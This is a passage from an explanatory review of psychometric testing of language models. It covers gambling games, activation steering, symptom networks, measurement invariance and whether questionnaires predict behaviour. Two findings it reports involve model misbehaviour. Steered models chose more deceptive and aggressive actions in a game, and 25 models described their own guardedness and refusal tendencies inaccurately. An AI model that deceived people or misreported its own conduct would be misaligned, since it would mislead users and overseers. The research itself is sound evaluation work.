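| Index with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.17 | **0.18** |
| Index with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | **0.22** | 0.17 |
| Games ending in bankruptcy | 3% | 36% |

Gemma and LLaMA score almost the same on the index, although one went bankrupt more than ten times as often as the other. In this game and two others, Gemma had the higher loss chasing score, while LLaMA bet larger shares and made more extreme bets. Combining these indicators into a single total hides this consistent difference between the models.

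### Reading the indicators inside two models

The correlations between indicators cannot show whether they share a cause. Researchers can test this more directly with a downloadable model by recording its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Lee and colleagues recorded these states just before each decision in the slot machine game, the investment game and a "mystery wheel", where the model could bet up to $30 without knowing the odds.

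The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a hidden state as a list of features, most of them zero. The study then fitted a formula, called a readout, to predict each indicator from the 200 most relevant features, and tested it on other games after removing the variation that the balance and round number could predict. The table gives R², the share of the remaining variation that the readout explained. A value below zero means the readout predicted worse than always guessing the average.

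| Model and game | Loss chasing | Aggressiveness | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
| Gemma, investment | 0.007 | 0.203 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, wheel | 0.107 | 0.072 | −0.022 |
| LLaMA, slot machine | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| LLaMA, investment | 0.021 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| LLaMA, wheel | 0.145 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

Loss chasing was the easiest of the three indicators to read on the wheel, while aggressiveness was usually the easiest in the other games. If one internal severity drove all three, the same indicators should be easy to read in every game. Part of the difference comes from the games themselves. Gemma almost never bet half its balance on the wheel, which left hardly any extreme betting to predict, and loss chasing varied little in the investment game. The readouts are also weak, with even the best one leaving 69 per cent of the variation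 unexplained.

Lee and colleagues next compared the games by fitting a readout for each one that distinguished decisions ending in bankruptcy from decisions to stop. A readout's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine measures how closely two directions agree (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles). In Gemma, the cosines between games were only 0.03 to 0.04 in absolute value, so the directions were nearly at right angles, as random directions also are when a state has thousands of dimensions.

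Games can have something in common even when their readouts have perpendicular weights. If two internal quantities always rise and fall together, and one readout uses the first while another uses the second, the weights are perpendicular but the predictions are the same. Something like this seems to happen in Gemma. A readout fitted to the full hidden states in one game ranked a bankruptcy above a stop in another game 75 to 92 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. In LLaMA, transfer worked moderately from the slot machine to the investment game and failed in the other direction. Readouts built from sparse features did not transfer between games.

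A weak shared component remained. Lee and colleagues found a direction common to two games and tested whether it could separate the endings in the third. In Gemma, it ranked the endings correctly 80 per cent of the time for the slot machine, 74 per cent for the investment game and 52 per cent for the wheel, while random directions reached 61 to 69 per cent. But games that end in bankruptcy also end with little money. With the balance removed from the hidden states, Gemma's shared direction did worse than random ones, while LLaMA's still did slightly better than random, at 66 to 67 per cent compared with 57 to 65. Gemma's shared "risk" signal may therefore mostly reflect a low balance.

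These comparisons are all between different games. To find out whether aggressiveness and loss chasing belong together, a researcher would also have to compare their directions within a single game, or change one and see whether the other changes too.

### Reading a risk and moving a bet

Lee and colleagues tried changing the hidden states. They sorted rounds by how boldly the model had bet, given its balance and the round number, and subtracted the average state in the most cautious quarter from the average in the boldest quarter. Adding this difference to Gemma's states during play raised its bets much more than adding random directions did. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent of the balance and LLaMA's from 21.1 to 15.9 per cent. Adding or removing the direction that the sparse readout used to predict aggressiveness made no clear difference.

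A readout predicts the size of a bet from the model's hidden state, so it only has to find something that correlates with large bets. It may find a by-product of the decision to bet more, and changing that by-product would not change the bet, because the model does not use it to choose how much to bet. A direction built from the difference between hidden states in bold and cautious rounds is more likely to include whatever sets the bet, because it includes everything that differs between them.

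This gap does not appear with every readout. When Lee and colleagues fitted a readout to Gemma's raw hidden states instead of sparse features, adding its direction raised the bets from 3.4 per cent of the balance at a negative dose to 20.6 per cent at the highest positive dose. They had no random directions for comparison, but the result suggests that the original readout failed because it used sparse features.

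Under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity, a direction that changes how much the model bets is the kind of evidence a measure of aggressiveness needs. This evidence does not justify the name "severity", because the direction might make the model choose larger amounts in any context. Lee and colleagues tested it only in betting games. Asking the altered model how much to tip a waiter would help to show whether the direction affects aggressiveness or just the size of the amounts the model chooses.

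The same experiments are also evidence against a single tendency to take risks. Gemma's directions for larger bets were fairly similar in the three games, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.67. But in the investment game, the direction for larger bets and the direction for risky choices were largely opposite, with a cosine of −0.67. Adding the slot machine's betting direction made Gemma bet more on the slot machine but choose risky investments less often, whereas a general tendency to take risks should have increased both. The comparison used only three random directions per game, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

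One result does connect aggressiveness with loss chasing. Adding the direction raised Gemma's bets slightly more after losses than after wins. But the smaller balance after a loss could explain the difference, as with the 2026 measure of loss chasing.

### A symptom network in language models

The best-developed case for clinical structure in language models uses the network account. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a different research group that included Borsboom, make this case in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*. They argue that self-reports and behaviour, including the betting in the gambling study, do not show whether anything like a disorder is at work inside a model. They looked for symptoms that activate and sustain one another, cause problems and resist correction.

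The researchers chose twelve symptoms of depression and mania in opposing pairs, such as guilt and lack of remorse, or risk-aversion and risk-seeking. They trained a version of the sparse autoencoder on labelled sentences to find a direction for each symptom in twelve models. Adding a direction made a model express that symptom, and they used the same tool to measure how strongly each answer expressed all twelve symptoms.

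In the main experiment, a model answered 30 questions about itself, such as "Do you generally have low self-esteem?", in each of 50 steps. For every question, it saw only its previous answers to the other 29. The researchers activated one symptom during the first 25 steps, on the four questions closest to it. Related symptoms became active too, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped. The depression symptoms formed one cluster and the mania symptoms another. A statistical search for causes found loops within each cluster and few links between them. The links were denser in larger models.

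The researchers tested whether the symptoms cause problems by having altered models counsel another model and play a game about collecting coconuts. Activating the negativity symptom, for example, reduced helpful choices and increased aggressive and deceptive ones. They tested whether the symptoms resist suppression by showing the models earlier answers given with either one or several symptoms active, then telling them to answer normally. Several symptoms together were harder to suppress than one, and this difference grew with model size.

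Lee, Hwang and colleagues consider three other explanations. They accept that the models match patterns in their training text, but see this as compatible with a symptom network. They consider the idea that the models are playing a persona too vague to test. They reject the explanation that the models tend to keep their answers consistent in meaning, because this tendency should have made answers about a single symptom the hardest to correct. They found the opposite, except in most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

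### Symptoms or learned associations

The experiments show that the models reproduce connections between symptoms and that changing one symptom affects the others, but they are much weaker evidence of anything beyond learned associations. The researchers told each model in the prompt that it was "capable of subjective experience" and asked it to describe that experience. When they stopped activating a symptom, the next prompt still contained 29 answers from the previous step, many of them gloomy. A model that was only staying in character would keep a loop of symptoms going by building on those answers.

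The causal search also assumes that the symptoms share no unmeasured cause. A hidden state representing "this speaker is depressed" would be such a cause and would make the structure reflective. Activating guilt might then raise the other symptoms through that state. The symptom directions may also overlap, because a single training sentence, written by a language model, could carry several symptom labels.

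The behavioural tests are partly circular. The options offered to the models included "apologize" and "self-blame", and a model pushed towards guilt could choose them because the words are related to guilt. The resistance test has a similar problem. In the single-symptom condition, the researchers activated one symptom in all 30 answers, whereas the answers with several symptoms had developed over many steps. The multi-symptom answers may have portrayed a more believable person, which would make a model more likely to stay in character.

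Clinical structure can also appear in a model that is only reading about patients. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used third-person descriptions from clinical instruments to build directions in a model's internal states for mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. On new passages, the texts that clinicians assigned to each group had the highest typical score on that group's direction. The bodily symptoms included changes in sleep and appetite, which the model cannot have. The model's states evidently carry knowledge about depression, whether or not anything in the model works like depression.

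*The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a critique of network theory, observes that the theory's supporters justify causal links between symptoms partly by what "makes sense", such as insomnia leading to fatigue. Language models learn from a large amount of text in which people explain one another this way, so a model could reproduce the theory's links even if some of them were wrong for patients.

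Several experiments could distinguish a symptom network from associations learned from text. Researchers could repeat the 50-step task with the traits of a pirate and an accountant. If those traits also formed clusters, kept one another active and resisted correction, the effect would apply to characters in general. Researchers could also ask the same questions about a fictional third person, since an identical network would suggest that the answers reflect knowledge of symptoms. They could pass only bets or coconut choices from one step to the next, so that no symptom words carried the state forward. The most informative comparison would use symptoms that writers often mention together but that do not drive one another in patients followed over time. If a model still linked those symptoms, the links would reflect how people write about them.

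## Comparing people and models on the same scale

A comparison of severity between people and language models requires measurement invariance. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues use William Meredith's 1993 definition, which in slightly altered notation is:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the respondent's level on the construct, g is the respondent's group, and the vertical bar means "given". Once the severity of a respondent's gambling is known, learning that the respondent is a woman, a Kazakh speaker or a language model should not change the expected distribution of answers.

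The groups may still differ in average severity. If men have more severe gambling problems than women, they should score higher on an invariant screen. But a man and a woman with equally severe problems should not give systematically different answers.

### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers cannot simply match respondents on it. Instead they fit the factor equation separately in each group:

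X = a₉ + λ₉ξ + e₉, where the subscript stands for the group

Researchers first let the intercept a, the loading λ and the noise e differ between groups. They then force them to be equal, one kind at a time, and check whether the equation fits the data clearly worse.

| Level | What is equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the answers have the same general structure |
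| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct goes with other things, such as debt |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | The spread of total scores and the share above a cut-off |

Researchers usually measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 0 if the factors fit the data no better than a model that treats the items as unrelated, and 1 if they fit perfectly. By a common rule, a level fails if imposing it lowers the CFI by 0.01 or more.

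If people and models have the same loadings on the PGSI, but the intercept is 0.5 higher for models on each of the nine questions, a model will average 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 points more than a person of equal severity. (Answers are whole numbers, so this could mean that a model picks the next higher answer half of the time.) When a person scores 0 and counts as a non-problem gambler, a model of equal severity will typically score 4 or 5 and count as moderate-risk. A response bias that adds the same amount to every answer has this effect.

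A researcher who knew the size of the shift could subtract it. Unequal loadings are harder to correct. If all intercepts are 0 and the loading is 0.5 for people and 0.25 for models, both groups average 0 points at a severity of 0, but at a severity of 2, people average 9 and models 4.5. The correction would therefore depend on the severity the researcher is trying to measure.

Noise matters most near a cut-off. Among respondents whose severity gives them an expected total of 6, about 7 per cent will reach the cut-off of 8 by chance if the noise has a standard deviation of one third of a point per question, and about 31 per cent will if it is a full point. A noisier group can therefore appear to contain more problem gamblers than a less noisy group with the same severity.

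### Gambling screens across sexes, languages and countries

Even a careful translation can change how a question works. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Bilingual Russian–Kazakh Problem Gambling Severity Index* (Tapalova, Suyundykova and colleagues, 2026) used independent translators to put the PGSI into both languages and back. The researchers interviewed 25 people per language about the wording, then compared 255 gamblers who answered in Russian with 219 who answered in Kazakh.

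The CFI was 0.984 with only the general structure held equal. Holding the loadings equal as well lowered it to 0.969, a drop of 0.015, so metric invariance failed by the usual rule. The next step lowered it by a further 0.006. For answers in ordered categories, this step equates thresholds, the points at which respondents move from one answer to the next, instead of intercepts. Tapalova and colleagues concluded that the two versions have a broadly similar structure but full invariance is not established.

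Their article also contains figures that seem to come from an earlier analysis, in which requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.001. That analysis apparently included the 541 survey respondents who had skipped the PGSI, nearly all because they had not gambled, and treated them as answering "never" to every question. Adding these all-zero responses raised Cronbach's alpha from 0.846 to 0.938. A researcher could make a screen look better in the same way by giving a zero to every model that refuses to gamble.

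The evidence on sex is more favourable. In *Initial Development and Psychometric Properties of the Gambling Disorder Test*, Pontes, Selak and colleagues (2025) gave 1,028 British adults a new four-item screen, which passed the scalar test for men and women. They could therefore compare average severity, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in women. However, fewer than half of the sample had gambled in the past year and only five people met the test's criterion for a disorder, so the result is weak evidence about severe gamblers.

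*Psychometrics, risk profiles, and policy attitudes toward gambling in Kazakhstan* (Buribayev and Khamzina, 2025) reports that Azizsoltani and colleagues found the PGSI invariant across sociodemographic groups and forms of gambling. The paper also reports "partial or full" invariance by language, sex and age in what appears to be the same Kazakh survey, but gives no test results.

Much of the international evidence does not test invariance. Tamini (2025) cites a Spanish validation of the PGSI with 659 sports gamblers, which found a single factor and an alpha of 0.97. In *Estimating the prevalence of adult problem gambling in Italy*, Barbaranelli, Vecchione and colleagues gave both the SOGS and the PGSI to 1,979 people and found a single factor in each. These results suggest that the questions are closely related to one another in both countries, but they do not show that a Spaniard and an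 Italian with a total of 6 have equally severe problems, because the intercepts and loadings may differ.

The different SOGS cut-offs that Lucas and colleagues report for men and women could mean that the screen is not invariant by sex. They could also come from differences between the men and women who sought treatment.

### Tests of factor structure in models

Comparing averages is much easier than testing invariance, and many studies do only that. Sühr and colleagues object that almost any result of such a comparison can be interpreted as a personality. On personality scales from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample were between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item will score 3 on any scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so it will look quite human. If a model's average is far from the human one, a researcher can say that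 the model has an unusual personality.

Sühr and colleagues (2023) tested the structure of the answers instead, giving a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Repeating the questionnaire produced too little variation to analyse, so they gave each model 100 short descriptions of fictional people, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga, and had it answer as each of them. The table shows the comparative fit index (CFI) for three factor structures when all items were in one conversation. The threshold for acceptable fit was 0.95.

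| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three sub-scales per trait | All five traits together | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

None of these structures fits well, even for people. The figure for people on all five traits also comes from a different questionnaire. With one factor per trait, the fit for GPT-4 is almost the same as for people, but splitting each trait into three sub-scales improves the fit for people and worsens it for both GPT models. That drop is odd because three correlated factors can reproduce anything a single factor can, so part of it may come from how the researchers specified or estimated the sub-scales.

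Adding a factor for the tendency to agree gave an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit to the human data, but for the models the calculation did not converge. Since no structure fitted the models' answers, Sühr and colleagues could not formally compare loadings and intercepts. Llama 2 had the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit on two of the three structures, which is another reason not to treat alpha as evidence of a trait.

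Peereboom and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, when they used repeated runs of each model instead of fictional people. On a 60-item questionnaire measuring six personality factors, the expected structure fitted the answers of their 365 human respondents only moderately (CFI 0.75). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced correlations above 1 between factors, which are impossible. It reached no solution for GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run.

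Exploratory factor analysis, which derives a structure from the data, grouped most items in the human responses as the theory predicts. In both GPT models that could be analysed, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, regardless of their content. Collecting 401 new responses at each of ten fixed temperatures did not produce a sensible structure either.

The later position paper by Sühr and colleagues examines one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 per cent. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them in every run.

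The gap between the two loadings does not by itself show that the item works differently for GPT-4. Both loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the respondents differ in the trait as well as on how the item works. Suppose the item works identically in both groups, with an unstandardised loading of 0.6 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1 among people, the standardised loading is 0.60. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.34 across runs of GPT-4, the standardised loading is 0.25. Runs of a single model might well differ that little.

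These models are all years out of date, but Meyer and colleagues' newer results for 56 models, which differed mostly in response bias, suggest the same thing. A two-factor structure, with one factor for the trait and one for the bias, might still be invariant across people and models. Even then, comparing total scores would confuse differences in the trait with differences in bias.

### What counts as a population of models

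These tests may have failed because models lack the human structure, or because the samples were unsuitable for finding it. Researchers have used three kinds of sample.

| Sample | Why the respondents differ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many models | Training data, size, developer | Related models are not independent |
| Many runs of one model | Random choice of words | There may be little variation except noise |
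| One model with many personas | Descriptions in the prompt | The structure may come from the descriptions |

A sample of many models is the closest equivalent to a sample of people, but it is unclear which models belong in it. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many adapted from a few originals and some built only for tasks such as writing code. Counting each model as an independent respondent ignores that many are related, as siblings in a survey would be.

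Survey researchers have a formula for this problem, the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues discuss in connection with repeated answers from the same model:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of respondents in each cluster and ρ (rho) is how strongly they resemble one another. Suppose 60 models come from six families of ten, with a ρ of 0.5 within each family. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so for estimating an average, the 60 models provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, which is far too few for a factor analysis of a nine-item screen.

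Running each model more often does not help, because 1,000 runs of each of 20 models are still a sample of 20 models. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time may give one 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

Having a model answer as different personas produces more variation but changes what the test measures. If its answers as 100 fictional people have the human factor structure, the model has reproduced how traits correlate in people. This would be useful for simulating surveys, but it would not show that the model has those traits itself. Failure to reproduce the structure is also ambiguous, because a persona description that mentions only hiking and yoga gives the model little information for answering questions about anxiety.

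A pattern found across many respondents may not hold within any one of them. Fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, the single factor in the PGSI describes how gamblers differ from one another. It does not show that one gambler's answers rise and fall together from month to month, and still less that one model's answers do so from run to run.

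Peereboom and colleagues argue that even if a model is more like an individual than a population, its scores on honesty and on dark traits should still correlate negatively across runs. The typing example shows why they may not. If one honest person filled in the questionnaire every day, most of the variation in their scores might come from mood or careless answers, and the correlation could be positive or negative. Likewise, a factor found across many models may not correspond to anything that varies within one of them. To learn how one agent's behaviour changes between conversations, researchers have to study that agent over many conversations.

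### Is the standard too strict?

A defender of using human questionnaires on models could reply that these questionnaires often fail invariance tests between groups of people too. According to *The Nine-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Scale (IGDS9-SF)*, a screen for problems with video games passed the scalar test across Sri Lanka, Turkey, Australia and the United States but failed the strict test by a wide margin (the CFI dropped by 0.147). Among the Sri Lankan students, strict invariance also looked doubtful by sex and type of game. Pontes and colleagues did not test strict invariance before comparing men and women, and the bilingual PGSI failed at the metric level. If researchers still use such screens across human groups, the argument goes, they cannot reject a comparison with models merely because it falls short of the ideal.

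The reply is correct that comparing average severity does not require strict invariance. Small failures can also be tolerable. In Kazakhstan, one factor fitted the answers reasonably well in both languages, so a researcher could look for the questions that differ between them and base the comparison on the others. But in the 2023 and 2024 studies, the language models' answers had no acceptable factor structure, so there were no corresponding loadings or intercepts to adjust. The human samples in those studies also fitted imperfectly, which weakens the contrast, but most of their items still grouped roughly as expected.

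Sühr and colleagues add that an instrument can fail either because the questionnaire is flawed or because the construct differs between the groups. A researcher can conclude that the scores are not comparable without knowing which is true.

Measurement invariance is necessary for comparing the severity of people and models, but it cannot show that a model has the attribute being measured, because the tests examine only the answers. If a developer trained a model to imitate thousands of real gamblers' questionnaires, including how their answers correlate, its simulated respondents could pass at all four levels whether or not the model had a gambling problem.

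### Comparisons that need no human baseline

Many practical questions about models require no comparison with people. A developer can run two versions of an agent through the same slot machine game, with the same prompt and number of games, and compare how often each goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy means the same thing for both versions, so this comparison needs no human data or factor model. The same is true when comparing an agent's bets before and after a change to its training.

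Rankings can also be useful without a human reference group. Didenko and colleagues, for example, ranked models by cultural values, and the ranking stayed much the same when the test conditions changed. Sühr and colleagues likewise accept benchmarks as a way to rank models, but they caution that rankings carry over reliably to related tasks only when the models have the same training data, which is rarely true of products from different companies.

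But once a developer interprets the ranking as measuring a trait, invariance between models becomes necessary. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 303 questions in its chemistry category and 1,763 in law. Extra training in law would raise a model's overall average, but few people would call the model more generally intelligent. A gambling index has the same weakness. If a developer trains one model never to raise its bet after a loss, its loss-chasing score and its index both fall, even if it keeps playing until the money is gone.

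People and models can play the same game, and a researcher can compare their bankruptcy rates without assuming that the construct of gambling severity applies to both. The result would describe that game under those conditions. Sühr and colleagues warn that a difference between people and a model on one task may not hold on another. For example, a model that goes bankrupt more often than people on a slot machine might go bankrupt less often than people at roulette.

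## Whether test scores predict what a model does

A developer may care more about whether a model's test score predicts its behaviour in other tasks than about how the model compares with people. Criterion evidence for such a prediction is a correlation between the score and a separately measured outcome, such as how often an agent overspends a budget. Convergent evidence is a correlation with other tests of the same or a related attribute. Known-groups evidence is a difference in scores between groups already known to differ, such as gamblers in treatment and people who never gamble.

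A score can predict an outcome without measuring the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent tends to choose the last option on any list. It will get a high total on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), where the last option is "almost always", and it will overspend if a supplier lists its most expensive product last. A developer can use the PGSI total to predict overspending until the supplier reorders the list. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes a similar risk in language-based psychological assessments, where a program may predict a score without measuring the intended construct.

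Evidence that a test score predicts behavior also requires an outcome that is separate from the score. Bankruptcy was not separate from the Irrationality Index. The score must be more stable than the clinical totals, which changed with the role a chatbot was assigned.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The researchers paired each questionnaire with a task that resembles ordinary chatbot use.

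| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How much more often stereotypical words appear in letters for the expected sex |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who say they are white or Black | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are |
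| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas | How often the advice favours a value such as care or authority |

In the convergent evidence, all three correlations had the direction found in people, but none was statistically significant. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism (the belief that women are pure and need protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. With 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant.

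The correlations may not reflect what the tests are meant to measure either. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed the answers of 50 models to 45 human questionnaires and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models. If that dimension were, for example, a trained habit of giving acceptable answers, models with a stronger habit would score lower on both sexism and racism, and the two tests would correlate whatever else they measured.

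Test scores predicted behaviour poorly in the 16 models that Jung and colleagues analysed, after they excluded one that did not follow the task instructions well enough. Scores for sexism and racism correlated negatively with the matching behaviour, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. The correlations for moral values were negative or weakly positive.

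Racial bias in the housing task generally grew with model size. The gap in neighbourhood quality, a sum of seven standardised indicators such as income and unemployment, was 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 3.21 for the largest. Larger models also tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire. This may be because small models contain too little information about Chicago to steer anyone to a particular neighbourhood, while large models contain enough about both the city and the acceptable answers to the questionnaire. Model size would then produce the negative correlation between questionnaire scores and housing bias. The questionnaire would still mislead a developer who used it to choose the least biased model.

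The result for sexism is less secure because the behaviour score is flawed. The printed list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" adds to the count and "his work" does not. Two letters that differ only in their pronouns would therefore look sexist.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Jung and colleagues used questions written for people, so they did not test whether models describe themselves more accurately when asked about their own typical behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

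A factor analysis of 240 of the items produced five factors, and 100 items remained in the final questionnaire. Its results on the usual internal checks were excellent. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.930 for every factor, and the factors from one half of the runs closely matched those from the other half (a similarity of at least 0.957, where 1 means identical loadings).

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent 20 ordinary user requests to each of the 25 models five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five factors. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the replies except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

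| Factor | Alpha | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.974 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either group's ratings. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average.

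Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of the gap between those ratings and the models' self-reports. Even a perfect self-report could correlate with the ratings only up to about the square root of their reliability. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, so the ceiling was about 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31 and the ceiling was about 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 was 71 per cent of the maximum. Yet the models' self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words they wrote (0.12).

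With only 25 models, the estimates for single factors are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The interval for the mean correlation (−0.07 to 0.18) rules out a moderate value, at least for these 20 requests. Guardedness scores might correlate more strongly with behaviour if the requests gave models more reason to refuse.

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports matched the AI judges' ratings much better than they matched the human ratings. The difference was barely significant in a single test, but it suggests that a developer who checks a questionnaire only against AI judges could overestimate its validity.

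Some of the gap already existed within Contreras's questionnaire, which included both statements to agree or disagree with and short scenarios with four possible actions. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, even for the same tendency (mean correlation of −0.07). If agreeing with a statement about caution does not predict a cautious choice in a written scenario, there is little reason to expect it to predict caution in a real conversation.

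### Questions about one specific task

Both studies compared answers about broad tendencies with particular actions. Broad attitudes predict particular actions poorly in people too. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing* (2025) cites the correspondence principle, which holds that a measure predicts an outcome best when both are equally specific. In one experiment, people's attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to a case of hair discrimination at work better than their general attitudes to Black people did.

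In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well a general personality questionnaire and items about the task itself, such as the intention to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, predicted the behaviour of 11 models. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for giving in to social pressure and 0.22 for risk-taking in the card game. The average across all task-specific measures for these three tasks was 0.40, close to the correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behaviour in people. Of the 88 correlations between personality scores and behaviour, only one was both significant and in the expected direction, fewer than chance alone would usually produce.

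These are correlations across runs of a single model, so they do not contradict the findings of Jung and colleagues or Contreras, who compared different models. The model could also see its earlier answers while it did the task, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after only evaluating it in the questionnaire. When they moved the task to a separate conversation, the link remained for honesty and implicit bias but not for social pressure. A developer who tests a model in one conversation and deploys it in another needs a link that holds across separate conversations.

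On implicit bias, the correlation within a conversation was −0.59, meaning models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. A reliable negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one, though the item would not measure what its wording suggests. But the direction varied by model. The average correlation across tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a rule that predicts one model's behavior may fail badly for another.

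### Models trained on depressed and paranoid choices

No models have been diagnosed, so researchers who want known groups to compare have to create them. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) did this by fine-tuning (further training) two small open-weight models. Another model wrote 1,000 everyday situations for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, based on DSM-5 criteria. Each situation came with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. The training rewarded the models only for giving the number of an unhealthy response, so they never practised writing about symptoms.

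Milano and Marocco then gave the models the Beck Depression Inventory and a paranoia scale. They restricted replies to the answer options, which made refusal impossible, and calculated the probability each model assigned to the pathological answers. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5, including two control models.

| What the training rewarded | Depression inventory | Paranoia scale |
|---|---|---|
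| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative choices with no clinical basis | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The results show that this kind of training changes scores on the scales, and that the scales together can distinguish the depressed model from the paranoid one, which is worthwhile known-groups evidence. The depression inventory is less specific on its own. The generally negative model scored almost the same on it as the depressed one, with overlapping confidence intervals, so a high score would not be enough to identify which training a model had received.

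The design cannot show that the inventory detects a depressed pattern of behaviour, because the training may have taught the models to recognise the inventory's vocabulary. The models produced only numbers, but they had to read the options to choose between them. One unhealthy response to a party invitation was "I won't go. I'll just bring everyone down anyway." A model that learns to pick such sentences will also pick the inventory's self-critical statements, which likewise come in numbered sets of four. The training situations and the inventory also cover many of the same symptoms, including worthlessness and indecision, so this is another case of criterion contamination.

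Milano and Marocco also had the models complete sentences. After "I feel", the most likely word changed from "grateful" in the healthy version to "tired" in the depressed one. The effect therefore extended beyond multiple-choice questions, but it could still be a learned preference for gloomy words. A stronger test would train a model on actions or sums of money, with no emotional wording, and then check whether its answers on the clinical scale changed. Researchers would also have to test conduct directly, for example by checking whether the depressed model gives up sooner on a difficult task.

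### Human-like bids in the St. Petersburg game

Even a behavioural score that matches the human average may not predict behaviour under slightly different rules. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, showed this with the St. Petersburg game, a classic problem in the theory of risk. A player pays to enter, and someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is:

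1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

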